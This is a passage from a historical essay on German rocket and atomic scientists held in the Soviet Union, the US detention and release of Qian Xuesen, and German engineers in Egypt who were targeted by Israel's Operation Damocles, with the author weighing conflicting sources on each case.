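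Ustinov decided in April 1950 to phase out advanced work on the island. Young Russian engineers were arriving to work beside the Germans and learn from them, and Gröttrup began to call himself a "walking dictionary." That December he refused to lead a project on a rocket that would burn toxic nitric acid. Johannes Hoch, a flight control expert, agreed to take his place, but the other Germans took this so badly that the authorities moved Hoch and five supporters to Moscow within days.

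The government punished Gröttrup only with a smaller home and a pay cut. The first twenty Germans, the least qualified, left the island in June 1951, and all but twenty of the rest were ordered to leave in June 1952. Gröttrup went home in November 1953. A few guidance and electronics experts stayed on in Moscow under new contracts, the last of them until 1958.

### How much the rocket engineers contributed

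Soviet accounts gave the Germans very little credit. The official 1969 encyclopedia of space flight mentioned no Germans in the Soviet program but covered those in America at length. Chertok wrote that the R-7, the intercontinental missile that launched the first satellite in 1957, had no German "birth marks." Willy Ley, a German-born historian and colleague of von Braun, went further and denied that the Germans had built anything or introduced any innovations for the Soviets.

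Other writers disagree. Olaf Przybilski, a historian at the Technical University of Dresden, pointed out in 1997 that the R-7 and a later Soviet moon rocket were conical, much like the rockets Gröttrup proposed. Kokonos and Johnson say that Soviet evaluators preferred the German R-14 to the R-3, and credit the Germans with helping the Soviet Union catch up with the United States and briefly overtake it. The NSA history concludes that the Germans let the Soviets "leap years ahead" of where they would otherwise have been.

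The evidence that the Germans contributed a great deal is strongest for the years up to about 1948. They wrote the technical studies, restored the production line and helped with the first launches, and the R-1 was a copy of their missile. Chertok himself acknowledged that German help had saved years of design and development. This is compatible with his remark about the R-7, a new rocket built almost a decade later.

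The evidence for the later designs is weaker. Soviet engineers saw everything that Gröttrup's team produced, so they could easily have borrowed from it, and Korolev's R-2 had a separating warhead like the one proposed for the G-1. But two teams improving the same missile could easily arrive at the same idea. A resemblance between two cones does not prove much either, and Zak notes that Russian sources have not confirmed Przybilski's claim. The NSA's own verdict rests on a curious basis, because the agency also states in its history that the Soviets did not produce any weapon the Germans had worked on, as far as the Germans knew, and they were in a poor position to know.

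Chertok and Zak disagree about why the Soviets paid for these designs and did not use them. Chertok blamed Korolev, who saw the Germans as competitors. Zak finds this naive, since Ustinov could easily have overruled Korolev. He points instead to Stalin's campaign against foreign influence, under which no German could run a secret weapons project. Zak thinks Ustinov wanted the Germans as tutors and as a source of second opinions that would keep pressure on Korolev. The duplicate specification of 1949 fits this explanation. If he is right, the G-4 had some value to the Soviets even if nobody ever meant to build it.

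### The atomic scientists

Most of the leading atomic specialists went east in 1945, more than a year before Osoaviakhim, and some had agreed to go. In May, Soviet visitors to the Berlin laboratory of Manfred von Ardenne, a physicist and inventor, suggested that he continue his research in the Soviet Union, and he accepted in writing. He then flew to Moscow, supposedly to sign a contract. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that about a hundred soldiers arrived ten minutes after he left for the airport and began packing up his laboratory. Von Ardenne later said he had chosen the Soviets freely, but Mick reports that the East German authorities kept a letter in which he had offered his services to the Americans.

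Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, went to the Soviet Union partly because he doubted that he could compete with American physicists. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production for the German company Auer, had less choice. Two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, and by his account he was away for 10 years.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet atomic program, told von Ardenne to build a bomb. Von Ardenne believed that anyone who did so would never see Germany again. He proposed that his institute work on enriching uranium and leave the bomb to the Russians, and after half an hour Beria's committee agreed. The Germans never worked directly on weapons design after that, although one Soviet physicist discussed some design problems with them. The first Soviet bomb followed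 the American design that Fuchs had passed on.

Riehl's group had the most urgent task. Working at a former munitions plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow, it had to make pure uranium metal for reactors. The Germans first used the process they knew from Auer. Then they learned from a Russian translation of the Smyth report, the American government's published account of its bomb project, that ether could purify uranium faster. They had the experience to turn this idea into a working plant within months. They worked out the details, bought the equipment from a ceramics factory in Germany and had the process ready by June 1946.

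Hertz and von Ardenne each ran an institute near Sukhumi, in Soviet Georgia, that worked mainly on separating the two kinds of uranium. In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors force uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter kind, which a bomb needs, passes through slightly faster. Smaller pores allow higher pressure, so the same plant can process more gas. The winning Soviet barrier design was a flat plate, and about a tenth of its pores were too large to separate anything. Two German groups developed tubular barriers. Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist, made his by mixing nickel with clove oil, squeezing the paste into tubes and baking them. These barriers could multiply a plant's capacity by 2 to 2.5 if its compressors could withstand the higher pressure.

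The first Soviet diffusion plant opened in 1948 and initially produced nothing. Hertz, Peter Thiessen and another German spent more than a month there with the Soviet experts, and Thiessen helped devise a coating against corrosion. Even then the plant reached only 75 percent enrichment, and a magnetic separator by the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich had to bring the uranium to the required 90 percent. Von Ardenne's magnetic separator was still giving trouble. At von Ardenne's institute, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe developed a light, inexpensive centrifuge that became very important to other countries later, though it mattered little to the first Soviet bombs.

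### The CIA's appraisal and Oleynikov's

The CIA (1957) wrote six reports on these scientists. The summary, the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, concluded that they had "greatly accelerated" all aspects of Soviet nuclear research, partly by freeing Soviet scientists to concentrate on weapons. Pavel Oleynikov, who had been a group leader at a Russian nuclear weapons center, later compared the returnees' accounts with newly opened Soviet ones. The two appraisals agree on uranium metal and barriers but not on everything:

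| Field | CIA | Oleynikov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium metal | Probably sped up by 6 to 12 months in 1946 | Direct effect on the first plutonium bomb |
| Isotope separation | Probably the second and third types of barrier in Soviet use, and instruments for measuring enrichment | Barriers and instruments used in the plants, and help in starting the first one |
| Reactors | Basic contributions to the program | Main idea, a reactor using beryllium, did not live up to expectations |
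| Heavy water | Probably significant | A "worthless investment" |

Burr (2018) explains in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* that the CIA's information came entirely from interviews with returned Germans and Austrians. These returnees could describe their own work well but had seldom learned what became of it. The Soviets often gave the same problem to a second group without Germans, passed the Germans' results to that group and sent the Germans almost nothing back.

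The CIA's estimate of Soviet production of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, shows the risk of relying on such witnesses. The CIA admitted that nobody had confirmed the work of the German group in Moscow. It still believed that a plant at Norilsk, in the far north, had expanded Soviet production so much that the country was considering two very large heavy-water reactors. In fact, impure ammonia had filled the plant's equipment with foam. The plant ran irregularly and at great expense until the government closed it in 1962.

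Soviet officials erred in the other direction when they dismissed the Germans as a few second-rate scientists. After the first bomb test in 1949, the state gave Riehl a first-class Stalin Prize and made him a Hero of Socialist Labor, and several of his colleagues won prizes too. These awards are imperfect evidence of how much the Germans contributed, but they were made in secret by a government that was campaigning against foreign influence and had little reason to flatter Germans.

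Oleynikov thinks that German uranium may have mattered more than German scientists. In May 1945 the main Soviet atomic laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. Two of its physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a German company had stored a large quantity in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns with that name, and in the tenth they found more than 100 tons in barrels at a leather tannery. Other finds brought the total to about 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough to start both the first Soviet research reactor, which needed 46 tons, and the first plutonium production reactor, which needed 150.

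Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, believed that this uranium saved a year, according to Khariton. Oleynikov estimates that German resources of all kinds saved up to five years. He includes electronics, instruments and calcium for making uranium metal, and assumes that the Soviets would otherwise have bought abroad what they lacked. His figure seems to depend on an American forecast that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb, which makes it much less reliable than Kurchatov's. The year saved by the uranium cannot simply be added to the CIA's 6 to 12 months, because Riehl's group would have had nothing to work on without the uranium. A saving of one to two years for the first bomb looks reasonable. Oleynikov also says that the Soviets would have succeeded without the Germans.

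### Guards, then years of routine work

The Soviets controlled their specialists' departure much more strictly than the Americans did. Many of the Germans had expected to stay for a year or two. At Obninsk, a reactor laboratory southwest of Moscow, the authorities put up a fence in 1948, around the time the first two-year contracts ran out. Two scientists declared a strike, apparently hoping to be sent home. The authorities arrested both and sentenced one, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, to 25 years in a labor camp.

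This was unusually harsh. Only a few dozen of the Germans were ever arrested, and at one institute thirteen specialists stayed away from work for a week without punishment. The security police usually just delayed a troublemaker's return by up to two years. That was a heavy penalty for people who mostly wanted to go home, but it could not make them inventive. At first many worked hard in the hope of an early release. But when they finished their projects they received new ones, and many concluded that good ideas only prolonged their stay. Mick describes leading scientists who refused new responsibilities after 1949 and colleagues who did only what was required. The Soviets could not easily tell whether a scientist had run out of ideas or was keeping them to himself.

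The suspicion was well founded. The specialists who joined Hoch in Moscow went home several years after the last of their less cooperative colleagues.

Isolation also made the Germans less useful. They could not follow current Soviet research, so their knowledge became outdated while the Soviets still had to pay for their high salaries and guards. The ministries wanted to be rid of them, but the leading scientists knew too much about recent Soviet work to be sent home right away. The Soviets therefore imposed a cooling-off period, moving people to unclassified or routine jobs until their secrets were out of date. For leading scientists, this took between one and five years.

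In the atomic program, the authorities gathered most of the scientists at Sukhumi in the fall of 1952, took them off classified work and let them publish papers for the first time since their arrival. The first group left for Germany in March 1955. Zippe spent two years in a transition camp in Kiev. Some rocket engineers on Gorodomlya had meanwhile been assigned to design an amphibious vehicle.

Von Ardenne's agreement with the Soviets let him take his Berlin equipment home. He used the money from a Stalin Prize to buy land for a private institute in East Germany.

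### Operation Dragon Return

In the late 1940s, British and American intelligence started Operation Dragon to identify the German scientists in the Soviet atomic program and find out when they would return. Under Dragon Return, the agencies secretly encouraged those who settled in East Germany to defect so that officers could interview them. The Soviet Union seems to have made little effort to keep the rocket engineers in the East, and many, including Gröttrup, soon reached West Germany. American and British officers apparently debriefed every rocket specialist who came back.

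The returning specialists' information was useful but dated. In August 1952, soon after most of the Gorodomlya group had returned, American, British and Canadian officials met at Wright Field, an air force base in Ohio. Their panel judged the Soviet rocket program comparable to the American one. It thought the Soviets could have a missile able to hit any part of the United States by 1958, but only if the government gave the work high priority. An aircraft company's representative called even that forecast "highly optimistic." The R-7 flew successfully in August 1957, so the panel's date was quite accurate. Its members had nevertheless seen little cause for alarm, perhaps because their witnesses knew nothing of the priority Korolev's work had received.

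The atomic scientists had been off secret work for longer, but their memories were still useful after this cooling-off period. The Germans at Obninsk had studied liquid metal as a reactor coolant without learning the results. When Soviet scientists presented such research at an international conference in 1955, they did not say where they had done it, but the CIA recognized the methods from the Germans' descriptions.

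The Soviets also asked specialists to promise secrecy. Heinz Barwich, who had shared a Stalin Prize with Hertz for work on the diffusion plant, became director of an East German nuclear institute. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he had dinner with American experts and a naval intelligence official and told them he had agreed to keep his knowledge secret. When they pressed him about gaseous diffusion, the conversation grew so tense that they had to change the subject. He defected in Geneva in 1964, while his wife crossed into West Berlin on forged papers.

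## The United States detains and then releases Qian Xuesen, 1950–1955

The United States held the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in Los Angeles County during the same period that the Soviet Union held German rocket engineers on an island. Qian, whom American documents call Hsue-shen Tsien, had entered the country as a student in 1935. He moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) the next year and took up rocketry with other students of the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. According to *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a profile by his old laboratory, GALCIT, he was on the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which did much of the early American work on rockets. After the war he helped study the German V-2 program for the US Army Air Forces. Princeton and Caltech then competed to make him a professor of jet propulsion, and Caltech won.

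Qian was a Chinese citizen and, from 1947, a permanent resident of the United States, so both countries could claim him. In this case the United States acts as the home state and China as the host, because the United States tried to keep him.

### Forbidden to leave and ordered to leave

On June 6, 1950, FBI agents told Qian that parties he had attended as a graduate student had been meetings of the Pasadena Communist Party. The government revoked his security clearance, and two weeks later he chose to leave. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist*, he had decided only the year before to become an American citizen.

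Lee DuBridge, Caltech's president, recalled in a Caltech oral history, *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)*, that Qian had asked only for a few months off to see his elderly parents. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official, heard of the plan and said that Qian should not go to China. According to DuBridge, somebody took this passing remark as an instruction, which led to Qian's arrest, and Kimball was furious when he learned of it.

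Customs officers first seized eight cases of Qian's luggage. Krige (2018), in *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer*, notes that the seizure order cited the Neutrality Act, the Espionage Act and the Export Control Act, and did not mention communism. It described the contents as technical data, "both classified and unclassified." A Caltech dean later said that Qian had packed only his own research and published books. Immigration officers arrested Qian on September 7 and released him on September 23 on $15,000 bail. These dates come from a Chinese account that the American negotiator Johnson (1955) relayed to Washington in *Telegram 354 from Geneva*.

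The government now had two conflicting cases against Qian. In the first, the immigration service wanted to deport him for denying Communist membership when he re-entered the country in 1947. The evidence was a typed list of people at a meeting, with "Tsien" written at the side. DuBridge saw a copy and thought the Communist group was real, but he believed Qian's explanation that he had been a lonely foreigner going to social evenings. In the second case, the government forbade Qian to leave because of what he knew. By March 1953 the *New York Times* was reporting that he was under both orders.

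Part of the explanation is procedural. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956) notes that immigration rules often required a technical arrest and a deportation order before an appeal or an official stay could begin. Qian went back to Caltech on parole. He needed permission to leave the county, and his colleague Clark Millikan had to swear to report him if he left without it. A press statement in the United States Delegation to the Geneva Conference's *Peking story (American prisoners in China)* (1954) nevertheless claimed that all Chinese in the United States enjoyed "complete freedom of movement."

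### The wider exit controls

About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists won the civil war in 1949. At first the State Department wanted them to go home. Wang (2010), in *Transnational Science during the Cold War*, quotes an official who told a conference in October 1949 that both peoples would benefit if as many as possible returned. Roughly 1,000 left in 1949 and 1950. The American government paid some or all of the fare for about 930 of the 1,300 who had left by the end of 1955.

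China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 led the United States to slowly reverse this policy. In September 1951, 21 students sailed for China on the *President Cleveland*. In Honolulu, immigration officers kept nine of them from reboarding and handed them a letter warning of a $5,000 fine or up to five years in prison if they tried to leave the country.

The government's legal authority to stop foreigners from leaving predated the war. In *Han-lee Mao v. Brownell* (1953), the D.C. Circuit traced it to the Passport Act of 1918, which Congress had amended in 1941 to let the president control foreigners' departures during the national emergency. A proclamation that November barred any departure "prejudicial to the interests of the United States," and a regulation applied this to anyone likely to hinder the national defense. A 1952 immigration law replaced the 1918 act but kept the power.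 Foreigners did not normally need permission to leave, so the government had to issue a separate order for each person it wanted to stop.

Han-Lee Mao, who had just earned a master's degree in oceanography, challenged in court the order keeping him in the United States. The immigration service argued that China might use his scientific training against American forces. In September 1953 the appeals court voided the order because the government could not detain a lawful resident without first giving him a hearing. The government could still detain residents after a hearing, and Mao might well have lost his. Still, from October 1953 to May 1954 it refused only four more people permission to leave. The Korean armistice of July 1953 could explain that low number as easily as the ruling.

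The controls stopped few people, but the counts vary. The delegation at Geneva said in May 1954 that 434 students had applied to leave since 1951 and that the government had refused 120. The State Department's *Telegram 694 to Geneva* lists 129 students with advanced technical training, and the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy counted about 150 orders. *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia, 2021) puts the total at roughly 175 scientists and students. By any of these counts, the controls directly stopped fewer than one in 25 of the Chinese who were in the country in 1949.

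Only 39 of those detained had left by the end of 1955, after the government had lifted the orders. The committee suspected that some had never wanted to go and had applied to satisfy the Communists while staying in America. But the committee was defending a policy it admired, and others clearly did want to go. The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) describes a researcher named Huang who joined 25 other students in a petition to President Eisenhower. Some of them had not seen their wives and children for years. Wang's explanation for the low number is simpler: the government had also relaxed its limits on employment, most of the detained students found jobs, and some changed their minds. If Wang is right, holding people for three or four years was enough to keep many of them permanently.

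### The bargain at Geneva

China was holding about 40 Americans on charges of espionage and economic crimes. The United States did not recognize the Chinese government, so the two sides first approached each other through a British diplomat, Humphrey Trevelyan, during the Geneva Conference of 1954. In the State Department's *396.1 GE/5–1854* (1954), a telegram to the American delegation, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked that Trevelyan make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" out of letting the Chinese go. Dulles added that the chances of freeing Americans might influence the standards the Justice Department used to decide who was too dangerous to release.

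In June 1954 the Defense Department informally reviewed the cases and found that Qian was the only person it could not let go. The State Department's *396.1 GE/6–1654* (1954) adds that "he no longer wishes to leave." But on June 15, 1955, he wrote to a senior Chinese official asking for help to return, so either the government was mistaken or he had changed his mind again.

By then Qian's was the only order still in force. The government revoked it on August 3, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (1955). China had released eleven American airmen on July 31, and formal talks between the two countries' ambassadors had opened in Geneva the next day. On August 7 the PRC Foreign Ministry (1955) sent its negotiator, Wang Bingnan, instructions on how to rebut the American claim that no restrictions remained. Wang brought up Qian's letter on August 8, and Johnson replied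 that Qian could go if he wanted to. The letter did not win Qian's freedom at that meeting, because the United States had lifted the order five days earlier.

On September 10 the two governments announced that each would let the other's civilians go home. Any Chinese who felt obstructed could ask the Indian embassy in Washington for help. Qian had booked passage for September 17, also on the *President Cleveland*.

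Both Krige and Wang describe Qian's release as part of an exchange for American prisoners. The State Department denied any side agreement and told the press that the United States had lifted all the restraining orders before the talks began, which was untrue in Qian's case. The timing and Dulles's telegram make an informal exchange more likely. Xia's documents show that, besides the return of its scientists, China wanted American recognition from the talks, and that its leaders feared the United States would stop talking once it had all its prisoners back.

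### What China gained

Qian became director of the Institute of Mechanics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, in 1956, the first head of the Fifth Academy, the defense ministry's new missile organization. Wang concludes that China decided to start a missile program in large part because Qian had returned.

The program's first missile was mostly Soviet. Under an October 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union supplied Korolev's R-2 missiles, along with drawings and engineers, to help China build a copy. The Soviet Union withdrew its specialists in summer 1960, and China launched its copy that November. A longer-range missile of China's own design failed on its first flight in 1962 and succeeded in 1964. A Shanghai museum devoted to Qian calls this a leap "from imitation to independent research and development." Krige objects that nobody can separate what a team learned abroad from what it worked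 out at home.

China would probably have copied Soviet missiles in the late 1950s even if Qian had stayed in California. His contribution is clearer before and after the period of Soviet help. He gave the leadership a reason to start before the Soviet Union had agreed to hand over the R-2, and he was there to direct the research after the Soviet engineers had left.

He was also one of many scientists who returned to China from abroad in this period. Between 1949 and 1956, 129 students who had returned from the United States joined the Academy of Sciences. Of these, 109 reached the rank of associate research fellow, filling a quarter of all such posts. In 1999 China gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, nine of whom had returned from abroad between 1949 and 1957. The nine do not include Qian Sanqiang, a leading figure in the nuclear program,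 who had trained in France and returned in 1948.

American controls came too late to stop some of the most important scientists. Deng Jiaxian earned his doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue in 1950, went home the same year, and became a main architect of China's nuclear weapons. Zhao Zhongyao, also a nuclear physicist, left in 1950 with about $50,000 worth of accelerator parts, which the FBI had inspected. American authorities had him detained in Japan on suspicion of carrying secret papers, then let him continue several months later. The Soviet Union also helped China build a uranium enrichment plant, but in 1959 it broke a promise to supply a sample bomb.

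### Whether his release was a mistake

The argument against letting Qian go is that the Defense Department had identified the one man on the list who could do real harm, and he then did roughly what it had feared. Others who fault the government's handling of the case argue that the United States drove him out. According to Macmillan's *The American Promise*, Kimball later called the deportation the stupidest thing the country had ever done. A 1999 congressional report said Qian had been a spy all along, but his defenders replied that the report offered no evidence.

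The dates support Kimball's view. Qian was planning to become a U.S. citizen in 1949, and decided to leave within two weeks of losing his clearance. The Shanghai museum quotes him as saying that he never meant to spend his life in America, but he said this after becoming a national hero in China, and it fits poorly with his plan to become a citizen. This doesn't prove that he would have stayed. He had family in China, and hundreds of other students went back there without a visit from the FBI.

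The two sides are also partly talking about different losses. The United States lost Qian's work on its own missiles when it revoked his clearance in June 1950, and detaining him did not restore it. After that, detention served only to keep his knowledge from China. By 1955 this was less valuable because China's ally, the Soviet Union, had working missiles, and the United States could trade him for something it wanted. Releasing him was defensible, but it followed from the much worse decision to revoke his clearance.

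The United States seems to have barred Qian from leaving indefinitely, rather than for a planned five years. The Defense Department still objected to his departure in 1954, and the order keeping him in the country ended while the State Department was negotiating for prisoners. A common explanation is instead that the government wanted his knowledge to go out of date, as in the Soviet cooling-off period for German scientists. Frank Marble, a close colleague, recalled in the Caltech Archives' *Frank and Ora Lee Marble Oral History Interview* that the deportation order was to take effect five years later, and he thought the order had specified the period.

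When Qian sailed for China in 1955, the secrets he had known in 1950 were five years old. This mattered little to China, which had no missile industry that could have used the latest American designs. It needed somebody who knew which specialists to train and how to organize them, and Qian's knowledge of that was still mostly current. He had also kept working, and in 1954, while still confined to Los Angeles County, he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on control theory, the mathematics used to guide missiles.

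Krige lists some of what Qian brought to Chinese engineering, including operations research and PERT, a method of scheduling large projects that he introduced to the space program in the 1960s. Krige treats these as things Qian had learned in America, but the US Navy developed PERT for its Polaris missile in the late 1950s, so Qian must have learned it after returning to China.

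## Egypt hires German rocket engineers, and Israel and West Germany respond, 1951–1969

A group of West German rocket engineers started working near Cairo in 1960. Unlike Germany in 1945, when von Braun signed his American contract, West Germany had a government that could object, with courts, embassies and a passport office. It disliked the engineers' work but never stopped them. Their rockets endangered Israel, which tried to stop the engineers with threats and bombs.

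### The first advisers

Egypt had been hiring Germans for years by then. In the early 1950s Wilhelm Fahrmbacher, a former general, led a group of 67 German veterans who trained the Egyptian army. Wilhelm Voss, who had run a huge state-owned industrial group under the Nazis, set out to build an arms industry. Some foreigners suspected that the West German government was behind these efforts. In 1952 the French newspaper *Le Figaro* speculated that Germany hoped to use the advisers to become a great power again, according to Becker's *Militärberater in Ägypten*.

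Egypt's first rocket project was small. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), a study based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives, describes the company CERVA, where former SS officer Rolf Engel developed missiles about five feet long. The missiles had little effect. CERVA closed in 1957, and Engel took a job in Italy.

Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956. President Gamal Abdel Nasser concluded from the fighting that rockets could let Egypt match Israel militarily.

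### Advertisements, private contracts and high pay

In the summer of 1958, advertisements for specialists appeared in German and Austrian newspapers. Working through two companies, the arms dealer Hassan Sayed Kamil eventually recruited up to 600 people, most of them for aircraft factories.

Most of the rocket engineers came from a research institute for jet propulsion in Stuttgart. Its founder, Eugen Sänger, went to Cairo in 1960 with Wolfgang Pilz, an engine specialist, and several younger colleagues. According to a summary in the Daily Alert, Sänger and Pilz had approached Egypt themselves the year before. Paul Goercke, a rocket expert, and Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist from Lörrach in southwestern Germany, also worked for the program. Heinz Krug, the institute's former business manager, ran a company in Munich called Intra, which bought special sheet metal, valves and test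 equipment for the rocket builders.

Before Egypt hired him, Pilz had worked at Peenemünde during the war and helped France develop a research rocket from 1947 to 1958. American analysts later described the smaller of Egypt's two rockets as a copy of the French Véronique by the same designer. Egypt therefore got some tacit knowledge that France had paid for.

Senior staff earned more than 7,000 Swiss francs a month, while a luxury apartment in Cairo cost 360 to 500 marks. Their contracts included two months of annual leave and free transport for their families, furniture and cars. They also had few prospects at home. West Germany could build aircraft again from 1955 but had agreed not to build rockets with a range of more than 32 kilometers. The Stuttgart institute had too many sponsors and too little clear direction.

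This case is close to sheltering because the range limit meant the engineers could not have built a long-range missile in West Germany. But the limit applied to what West Germany itself built, and did not forbid German citizens to build such a missile for someone else.

Money and interesting work explain most of the recruitment, but perhaps not all of it. Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defense minister, thought most of the engineers were there only for the money. The magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 1963 that a minority saw Nasser as the man who would continue Hitler's fight against the Jews. Hagemann (2023), in *Die Straße der Störche*, also considers mixed motives and notes that the engineers knew their rockets could be used for weather research or war.

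Pilz always denied working on a weapon. He told a television interviewer that his work was "not directed against Israel in any way," according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. He later described the project as a teaching contract that involved some training rockets. But Israeli intelligence obtained a letter of March 24, 1962, in which he ordered parts for 900 rockets, including 2,700 gyroscopes.

### Rockets without guidance

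By Pilz's account, his team never had more than twenty Germans, and more than half of them were young engineers and technicians. Egyptian groups did the practical work and the Germans checked it. A US intelligence estimate, *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (National Security Archive, May 1963), put the number of German scientists and engineers working on the missiles at 10 to 15. The figure of 500 German rocket technicians in Elsässer's *Raketen gegen Israel* (1998) is a rough count of all the Germans in the arms program, most of whom were building aircraft.

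The team worked quickly at first. It began testing engines on the ground early in 1961 at Factory 333, in the Cairo suburb of Heliopolis. In July 1962 Egypt launched four rockets and then paraded about twenty more through Cairo. Nasser announced that they could reach targets just south of Beirut, which implied they could hit anywhere in Israel. Riegler gives the larger type, El-Kahir ("Conqueror"), a range of about 350 miles and the smaller, El-Zafir ("Victor"), about 175. Time's *Middle East* reported 370 and 230 miles, but said the rockets' reliability was doubtful.

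American analysts were less impressed than the crowds. The larger rocket was a research rocket that Egypt was still trying to turn into a missile, and the versions in the parade differed from the ones that had flown. The analysts thought it could carry about 500 pounds for about 230 miles, roughly a quarter of what the V-2 had carried over a similar distance in 1944. They considered the smaller rocket virtually useless as a weapon because it could carry only 130 pounds and had no guidance.

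Guidance was the main problem with the larger rocket too. Work on it was at an early stage in 1963, and in 1965 the Austrian ambassador in Cairo heard that the rockets still lacked a guidance system, by far the hardest part to build. In December 1963, a second US estimate, the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), predicted that half the missiles would land more than 5 to 10 miles from their target and called their military value "trifling." Israeli leaders replied that even inaccurate missiles could disrupt the mobilization of their army. An Israeli official later said it made no difference if a rocket aimed at Tel Aviv hit Haifa.

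Egypt could not solve this problem by hiring a few more engineers. Its test range apparently had no measuring instruments, so the team would have learned little from each flight. Its factories could not make the precision parts, and many of the best European companies did not want to supply them. Even von Braun's team had relied on large American companies to build the Redstone. The analysts concluded in May 1963 that the missile effort was "totally dependent on outside assistance" and could not continue if the Germans left or the imported parts stopped.

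### Aircraft engines from an Austrian team

The aircraft program was much larger. At Factory 36, near Helwan, south of Cairo, employees of the German aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt built the HA-200, a jet trainer he had developed in Spain. They also worked on the HA-300, a supersonic fighter that Spain had dropped because it cost too much. Messerschmitt sold Egypt a license for the trainer and came as an adviser, but refused to move there.

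Factory 135 was to build the fighter's engine. Its director, Ferdinand Brandner, was an Austrian who had joined the Nazi Party when it was still illegal in Austria. He had designed engines for the aircraft company Junkers during the war, and the Soviet Union then put him to work for several years. He had just become technical director of Austrian Airlines when Egypt made him an offer. He accepted and became a millionaire. Most of his team were Austrians and East Germans. He said he had chosen them himself over thirty years in the business and had never asked whether they had been in the Nazi Party.

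By November 1961 Egypt had finished 6 of a planned 60 trainers. Brandner blamed Messerschmitt's people, and later also unreliable contractors, wage disputes and a shortage of foreign currency. In 1965 he said the engine was still two years from completion. It also did not fit the Messerschmitt airframe, which the other factory would have to rebuild. Egyptian industry could not make ejection seats or a transparent plastic that would survive supersonic flight.

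Egypt's vice president, Zakaria Mohieddin, told the Austrian ambassador in February 1965 that the program's importance lay in training Egyptian engineers and stimulating the country's industry. He may have been right about the training, but officials also tend to defend delayed fighter programs this way.

### Israel's campaign against the engineers

Israel began watching some of the engineers in 1959, when agents of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, started following Pilz in West Germany. They photographed papers in his Cologne laboratory after getting the police to quarantine a guard dog. The Mossad later sent engineers threatening letters signed "The Gideonites." The violence took place in 1962 and early 1963, during what became known as Operation Damocles.

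Many accounts date the start of the violence to July 7, 1962, when Kamil's wife died in the crash of a small chartered plane in northwestern Germany. She was the only passenger, and Kamil had changed his plans at the last minute. Witnesses saw the plane flying slowly and very low, and the pilot sent no distress signal. These details do not establish sabotage. Hagemann discusses the crash in a chapter on the operation "and what people took for it."

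Krug disappeared in Munich on September 11, 1962. The police found his Mercedes two days later but never found him. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, the Mossad used the former SS commando Otto Skorzeny to lure Krug with a promise of protection, and Skorzeny killed him. Riegler reports an Israeli account in which the Mossad first approached Skorzeny in August 1963, eleven months after Krug disappeared. If that date is correct, Skorzeny cannot have killed Krug for the Mossad. Riegler also warns that much of the literature on the operation lacks references and that some of its writers are close to Israel's security services.

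On November 27 a letter bomb addressed to Pilz badly injured his secretary, Hannelore Wende. The next day a parcel exploded in the mail room of Factory 333, killing five Egyptian workers and injuring ten. Wolfgang Lotz, an Israeli agent who posed in Cairo as a German war veteran and horse breeder, had mailed some of the letters and bombs. Riegler cites a book stating that West German intelligence had helped train Lotz. If so, one part of the West German state was helping Israel while others were trying to stay out of the matter.

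On February 20, 1963, a man approached Kleinwächter's car in Lörrach, asked him for information and shot at him through the window. The bullet stuck in his woolen scarf.

Ten days later the campaign became public. Two men met Goercke's adult children, Heidi and Rainer, at a hotel in Basel, Switzerland. One was Joseph Ben-Gal, who said he worked for Israel's education ministry. The other was Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had briefly worked for Egypt. Ben-Gal told Heidi Goercke to fly to Cairo within three days and persuade her father to quit by the end of March. Otherwise, he said, nobody could guarantee her father's safety. Ben-Gal described an organization of former concentration camp prisoners that would not shrink from murder, bombings or abductions. The police were listening and arrested both men.

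This conversation is better evidence of Israel's responsibility than most of the spy stories, because a court examined it. The Austrian embassy in Tel Aviv also reported that people there did not deny that Israelis had carried out the attacks, either as agents or with the intelligence service's knowledge. In June the Basel court convicted Ben-Gal and Joklik of coercion but sentenced them to only two months in prison, partly because it accepted that Ben-Gal believed his country was in mortal danger. Switzerland refused to extradite them to West Germany.

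Judging by the American estimate, Israel's choice of targets made some sense. If the program depended on a dozen engineers and imported parts, removing a few engineers and the man who bought the parts could have ended it. But Israel was attacking people in West Germany, whose help it badly needed. West Germany was secretly supplying Israel with weapons and had promised it about $500 million in credit.

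### Joklik's radioactive warheads

Joklik had gone to the Israeli embassy in Vienna in October 1962 and offered information. Mossad officers then questioned him in Israel for four days. He described two secret Egyptian projects. "Ibis" would fill warheads with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, to contaminate the area where they landed. "Cleopatra" would produce two atomic bombs, with uranium bought partly in the United States and enriched in centrifuges in Germany and the Netherlands. He said he had bought cobalt-60 himself and sent it to a gynecologist in Cairo who was the sister of the arms program's head.

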